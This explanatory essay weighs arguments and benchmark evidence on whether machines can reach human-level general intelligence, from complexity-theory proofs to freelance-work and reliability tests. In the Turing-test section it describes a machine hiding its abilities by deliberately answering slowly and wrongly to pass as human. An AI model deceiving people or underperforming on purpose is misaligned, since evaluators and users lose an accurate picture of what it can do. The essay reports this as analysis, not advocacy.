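The contradiction depends on the assumption that some problems in the complexity class NP are not in the class BPP. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. BPP contains those that a program making random choices can solve quickly with only a small chance of error. If every problem in NP were also in BPP, a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance could exist. Computer scientists widely believe the assumption is true, but nobody has proved it.

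Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human only until someone tests it rigorously. They conclude the same about systems built for a single ability, such as language or perception, and about attempts to build a mind piece by piece.

### Guerzhoy's reply

The second step of the proof gives M data unrelated to people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the central error. The informal problem is to learn from human behavior, but the proof needs a method that learns from any data a fast program could generate. A method might work on human behavior and fail on Hirahara's samples. The theorem therefore shows that some patterns cannot be learned quickly, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s, but not that human behavior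 is one of them.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behavior with image recognition. Nothing in the mathematics changes, so the same reasoning would prove that no program can learn to classify the photographs in the well-known ImageNet collection. Programs have done this well since 2012. The reasoning would even prove that no program can learn the trivial task of deciding whether an image is brighter or darker than average gray.

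Language models provide a similar test, in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is the behavior. A model typically has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, so a random choice will rarely make sense, but trained models nearly always choose one that a person might have written. One success at one size cannot refute a theorem about how the computation a problem requires grows with its size. But van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in their formula, which is false for written language.

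Human data have a lot of structure. Chess players obey the rules of chess, and natural images contain edges, surfaces and objects. Every learning method also has biases that make some patterns easier to find than others. Convolutional networks, for example, are built to look for the same small features all over an image, which suits photographs. No method is best on every kind of data, but one method can be much better than the rest on the kind that people produce. Guerzhoy notes that any repaired proof would have to take these biases into account, although their omission is not the error in the current proof.

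People can carry out algorithms whose results are very hard to predict, and this fact might be used to repair the argument. For example, if someone encrypted a message with a secret list of random numbers, no program could learn to predict the result without the list. Another person could not predict it either, so a machine could match people without being able to do so. If the data included the list and the written steps of the encryption, learning to predict the result could become easy.

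Van Rooij and colleagues stress that their proof covers only data that a fast program could generate. Human behavior would meet that condition if the brain is such a program. Guerzhoy answers that the condition excludes far too little, because it also admits codes designed to be unpredictable and strings of symbols that no person would write. In a 2026 paper on combining psychology with AI, announced by Radboud University, van Rooij and Guest still cite the theorem and call AI systems decoys.

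Guerzhoy's objection succeeds, because a proof about all data that looks learnable cannot settle a question about one particular kind. Guerzhoy acknowledges that the objection does not show that human-level intelligence is learnable. Someone could still find a proof that uses the real structure of human behavior, but they would first need a mathematical description of that structure, which nobody has.

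### Worst cases and actual cases

Intractability results usually describe the worst case. They establish that no fast method solves every instance of a problem, but the instances people care about may be much easier. Guerzhoy's example is SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every condition in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true. SAT is NP-hard in general, but a fast method exists when each condition has only two parts.

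The traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places, is also NP-hard. Mathematicians have nevertheless found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it is the shortest. For a delivery company, a route a few percent longer than the shortest is good enough.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen disputes the broader claim that AI must remain weak because many problems become steeply harder as they grow. Branwen argues that this claim ignores extra computing resources, large differences in speed between methods of the same theoretical class, and the large reward that a slight advantage in intelligence can bring. For example, a chess player can win by playing slightly better than the opponent, without solving chess.

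Worst-case results are still a useful rough guide. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Complexity No Bar to AI* calls them a decent heuristic, especially when they also cover average cases and approximate answers. But they can mislead even when the mathematics is beyond doubt. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues that complexity theory accurately measures how hard it is to discover proofs. No program can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Mathematicians have still proved thousands of theorems, and AI systems have proved Valiant's conjecture, because they only had to prove one statement at a time.

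The same commenter adds that if complexity ruled out general intelligence, people would not have it. This is right about running an intelligent system, since brains do it on about 20 watts. It is less clearly right about finding one. The selection effect applies again, since people would exist to make the argument even if evolution had found the brain by a fluke.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that skeptics who accept that the brain is physical face a dilemma. If producing beings with human-level language is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth or P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists reject P = NP, but Guerzhoy finds it easier to believe than the unlikely event.

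Skeptics can avoid both options by giving up the claim of intractability. That claim concerns how the resources needed grow across an endless family of problems, whereas evolution had to find only one kind of brain, of one limited size, and engineers have to find only one program that matches it. The search could still require extremely large resources. How large depends on which programs would work and how people look for them, and no existing theorem determines it.

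## What evidence would establish human-level general intelligence

A working example would settle whether engineers can find a program that matches the human brain, but people would first have to agree that the program did match it. Researchers have chosen very different tasks, standards of performance and groups of people for comparison.

### Passing as a person

In 1950 Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

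Language models have passed a version of the Turing test. In an experiment published in 2025 by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, interrogators spent five minutes chatting with both a person and GPT-4.5, which was told to adopt a particular character. They picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. Yet GPT-4.5 could not do most of the work that people do at a computer.

A few minutes of conversation test very few abilities, and a machine can win by hiding what it can do. In Turing's sample dialogue, the machine waits about thirty seconds before adding two five-digit numbers and then gets the sum wrong, because a quick and correct answer would reveal that it is a machine. The game becomes much harder if experts question the machine for days and can set it any task that fits in a text message. But most of the difficulty then comes from the tasks, which the experts could grade directly.

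### Levels of performance

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI systems by the range of tasks they can do and how well they do them. An "emerging" AGI does a wide range of non-physical tasks about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one matches the top tenth of skilled adults. They rated ChatGPT and similar systems of the time as "emerging". Their scale gives graded levels rather than a yes-or-no answer. However, they did not specify which tasks a test should include, and a system's level depends heavily on that choice.

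Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and one of Morris's co-authors, uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, even if it can't match the best scientists or composers. Legg has suggested first testing the system on a large set of tasks for which typical human performance is known. If it passes them all, a team would then search for other cognitive tasks that people can typically do but the system can't. This search can cover tasks nobody thought of beforehand, but a system could pass because the team did not look hard enough.

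### Tests of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. It selects ten broad abilities from the theory, adapts tests designed for people, and gives each ability 10 percent of the total score.

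| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 percent | 57 percent |

Neither model earned any points for storing long-term memories, which includes learning continually from recent experience. Bouchard pointed out this gap. A system could score 90 percent without this ability, but an employee who forgot each day's work overnight could not hold most jobs. A system can therefore score high despite a serious weakness, and only a score of 100 percent counts as AGI under this definition.

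Psychologists fixed the list of abilities before anyone tested a machine, so developers cannot pass by choosing the abilities their system has. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls this a strength, but notes that the definition's breadth comes from covering many abilities rather than from testing how a system copes with unfamiliar conditions. The definition also excludes the ability to act independently, and does not specify whether a system that succeeds only when prompted should count.

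The same score on a human test is also weaker evidence about a machine's untested abilities than about a person's. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can infer a lot about a person from a fairly short battery. A machine's abilities need not go together in this way, and a model can get full marks in mathematics but still miscount the cups in a photograph.

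### Learning and discovery

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. The resulting test, ARC, consists of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

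*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduces a harder version of the test, reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the original private puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent on the original version within the test's cost limit, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computation. The score alone therefore leaves out much of the efficiency Chollet wanted to measure. The original puzzles were also too easy to cover the full range of human ability. Highly intelligent people could solve over 97 percent of them without much effort, so a machine could get nearly full marks and still reason less well than those people. The puzzles also test almost no knowledge or language.

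Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. If they filtered the training text carefully, the system could not have read the theory.

Passing this test would be strong evidence that a machine can make a fundamental discovery, but not that it could manage a team or learn an ordinary job. Failure would show little, because almost every person would fail too. Developers would also have far less text to train on than they use for current models. The proposal fits Hassabis's view that AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities, including Einstein's. A machine could meet Legg's minimal standard long before it could pass this test.

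### Whether AGI is a useful goal

Partly because of these disagreements, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues want the field to give up AGI as a goal (*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). They argue that a shared term makes people think they agree on an aim when they do not. A vague concept also makes claims hard to refute, since researchers can interpret almost any result as progress. They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

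They add that definitions of AGI contain value judgments. They think OpenAI's definition, for instance, which is based on performance at "economically valuable work", reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones. The ten equal weights in Hendrycks and colleagues' score are another example, because no measurement could show that hearing should count as much as reasoning.

Disagreement over the definition of general intelligence is a good reason to state exactly which abilities a test covers. The question of feasibility can still be answered, because a machine could satisfy every reasonable definition at once. The choice of definition matters most for systems that meet some definitions and fail others, as current systems do. For these systems, results on particular tasks are more informative than deciding whether they count as AGI.

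### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on work that clients had paid for. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers, bought samples of their past work, added some projects from other sources, and kept 240 of the projects after checking them. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

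An AI system receives a client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Three evaluators compare the result with a professional's version. The system succeeds if at least two of them decide that its work satisfies the instructions at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time.

In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Some systems delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. They did better at sound effects, logos, report writing and interactive charts.

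| Date | Best system | Projects completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 percent |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 percent |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 percent |

More generous test conditions account for part of the rise. Systems originally had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 most models had $50 per project, and Fable 5, which costs more to run, had $150. Each had up to 24 hours and a computer with over 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticized the work, and the model revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out.

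Improvements in the models themselves also matter. Fable 5.2 more than doubled the score of the previous version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Human evaluators are essential to this result. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with people about earlier models, but it put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 percent, while people put it at 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to see the difference.

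The results also limit what people can conclude from METR's time horizons, which are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. On the freelance projects, models were no less successful when the work took people longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

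Human-level intelligence doesn't require matching a freelancer on every project, because each freelancer is a specialist and nobody is a professional in all 23 categories. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly distinguish human-level AI from "economy-level AI", which would have the combined skills of many workers. Fable 5.2's successes probably span more kinds of work than any one person could do professionally, even though it fell short of the specialist on most projects.

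Even a perfect score would not establish human-level general intelligence, because jobs usually demand more than the test covers. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team, and they gave the system everything it needed at the start of each project. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

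### Humanity's First Exam

A person who can do a difficult job can usually also do easy tasks reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is true of AI systems, using 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group require the same skill but differ in their details. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

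Kelly and colleagues began with AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They used a question to start a group only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. At least three of four people also had to get it right using only pen and paper or a blank document.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a single answer was right, and how likely a model was to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. If a model gave c correct answers out of six to a question, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is

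C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Five correct answers out of six give 5/15, or one third, so a single mistake is costly. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Single answer correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 percent | 92.4 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 percent | 86.9 percent |
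| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 percent | 85.8 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 percent | 83.4 percent |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 percent | 80.5 percent |
| Average | 96.9 percent | 85.8 percent |

Much of the difference between the columns arises because getting 16 answers in a row right is harder than getting one right. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8 percent chance of getting each answer right, it would get 16 in a row 0.978<sup>16</sup>, or about 70 percent, of the time. It did better than that because it made most of its mistakes on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

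These figures do not show that the best models are less reliable than people. On the opening questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, people were right 90.8 percent of the time, below the single-answer score of every model in the table. The selection favored people, because it removed questions that most of them got wrong. Each person answered a question only once, so nobody knows how often a person would get all 16 tries right. If people made mistakes independently at the same rate, they would do so 0.908<sup>16</sup> of the time, or about 21 percent. The true figure is probably higher, since people also tend to repeat their mistakes.

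Models and people do badly on different kinds of questions. Misreading an image caused 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, most often because they miscounted objects or misjudged a position or direction. Across all 315 opening questions that Kelly and colleagues considered, people did best on images and worst on mathematics and following rules, while models did the opposite.

More reasoning does not remove this weakness. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of answering all 16 correctly fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on images. Legg's definition requires a system to do everything people typically can, so a model that beats the human average can still fail to meet it if it miscounts keys on a ring.

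In 8 percent of the wrong answers, a model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though a change in the wording had made that solution wrong. Such mistakes suggest that models sometimes recall an answer when they should work one out. A test that reuses familiar questions would mark those recalled answers correct.

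### What test scores can hide

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that high test scores are poor evidence of ability, partly because a test's questions or answers can get into a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. They cite a study in which researchers hid wrong options from multiple-choice questions and commercial models could guess what the hidden options were. This is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. They also cite a review of 55 studies, which found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

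Their other reason is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This can raise a company's ranking without improving its models.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming problems from public software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after auditing 138 of the problems and finding material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the audit covered problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, where flaws were most likely to turn up, rather than a random sample. The audit found about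 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the whole test.

Most of these flaws made models look worse than they were, although Landgrebe and Smith list them as evidence that the test overstated ability. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. If a model could not fairly solve any of the 82 flawed problems, the highest score it could fairly get would be 83.6 percent, and the best model had already reached 80.9 percent.

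The audit's findings on contamination support them better. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the name from the software's release notes.

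Landgrebe and Smith contrast scores above 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified with scores of about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark meant to resist contamination, though they grant that its problems are also harder. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI also estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and no longer recommends the benchmark. A model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most about 70 percent, so the best model must have passed some broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

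### Evidence that avoids these problems

Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad test does not show that an ability is missing. Some of the evidence from 2026 is also not open to their objections. Contamination cannot explain the AI proofs of open conjectures, and Goodhart's law does not apply because the proof was the goal rather than a proxy for it. This evidence is very strong, but it covers only mathematics.

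The Remote Labor Index covers many more kinds of work and is well protected against contamination. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects private, and nobody can find the project descriptions through a web search. Developers can train their systems on similar work, but a system that improved at architecture, video and data analysis this way would have gained real abilities. Kelly and colleagues likewise keep 432 of their 544 questions private. Private tests can still leak, because testers usually have to send the questions to a company's servers to run its models.

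Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests whose material is constantly renewed, absent from the training data, and impossible for developers to optimize for. The Remote Labor Index does not meet all of these conditions, since its projects stay the same. Still, a rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent on mostly private projects is hard to reconcile with their view that high scores mainly reflect familiarity with the test.

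### Observations that would count against each position

A single machine that met the strictest definitions would show that human-level general intelligence is possible in a machine. Because a better design might always exist, evidence that it is impossible in principle would have to come from studying nervous systems, not from failed machines, however many there were.

| Position | Observation that would count most against it | Has anyone made it? |
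|---|---|---|
| A machine equal to the brain must be possible | Computer models of a small nervous system keep failing after researchers have measured everything that could matter | No. Nobody has measured even a worm's nervous system that thoroughly. |
| It is impossible | A machine does, and learns to do, the range of cognitive tasks that people can, including new tasks on private tests | Only in part. AI systems have proved open conjectures and completed 41.3 percent of the freelance projects, but none has matched people across the whole range. |
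| It is unproven, and there is no clear path | Each advance helps to produce the next, and the gains extend to work that is hard to check and to learning on the job | Only in part. Advances have built on one another in programming and mathematics, and freelance scores have risen quickly, but learning on the job remains a gap. |
| Learned systems have supplied the path | Progress stops well short of human ability despite more computation and new training methods | No. Scores were still rising in November 2026, although models remained weak at judgment and at learning after training. |
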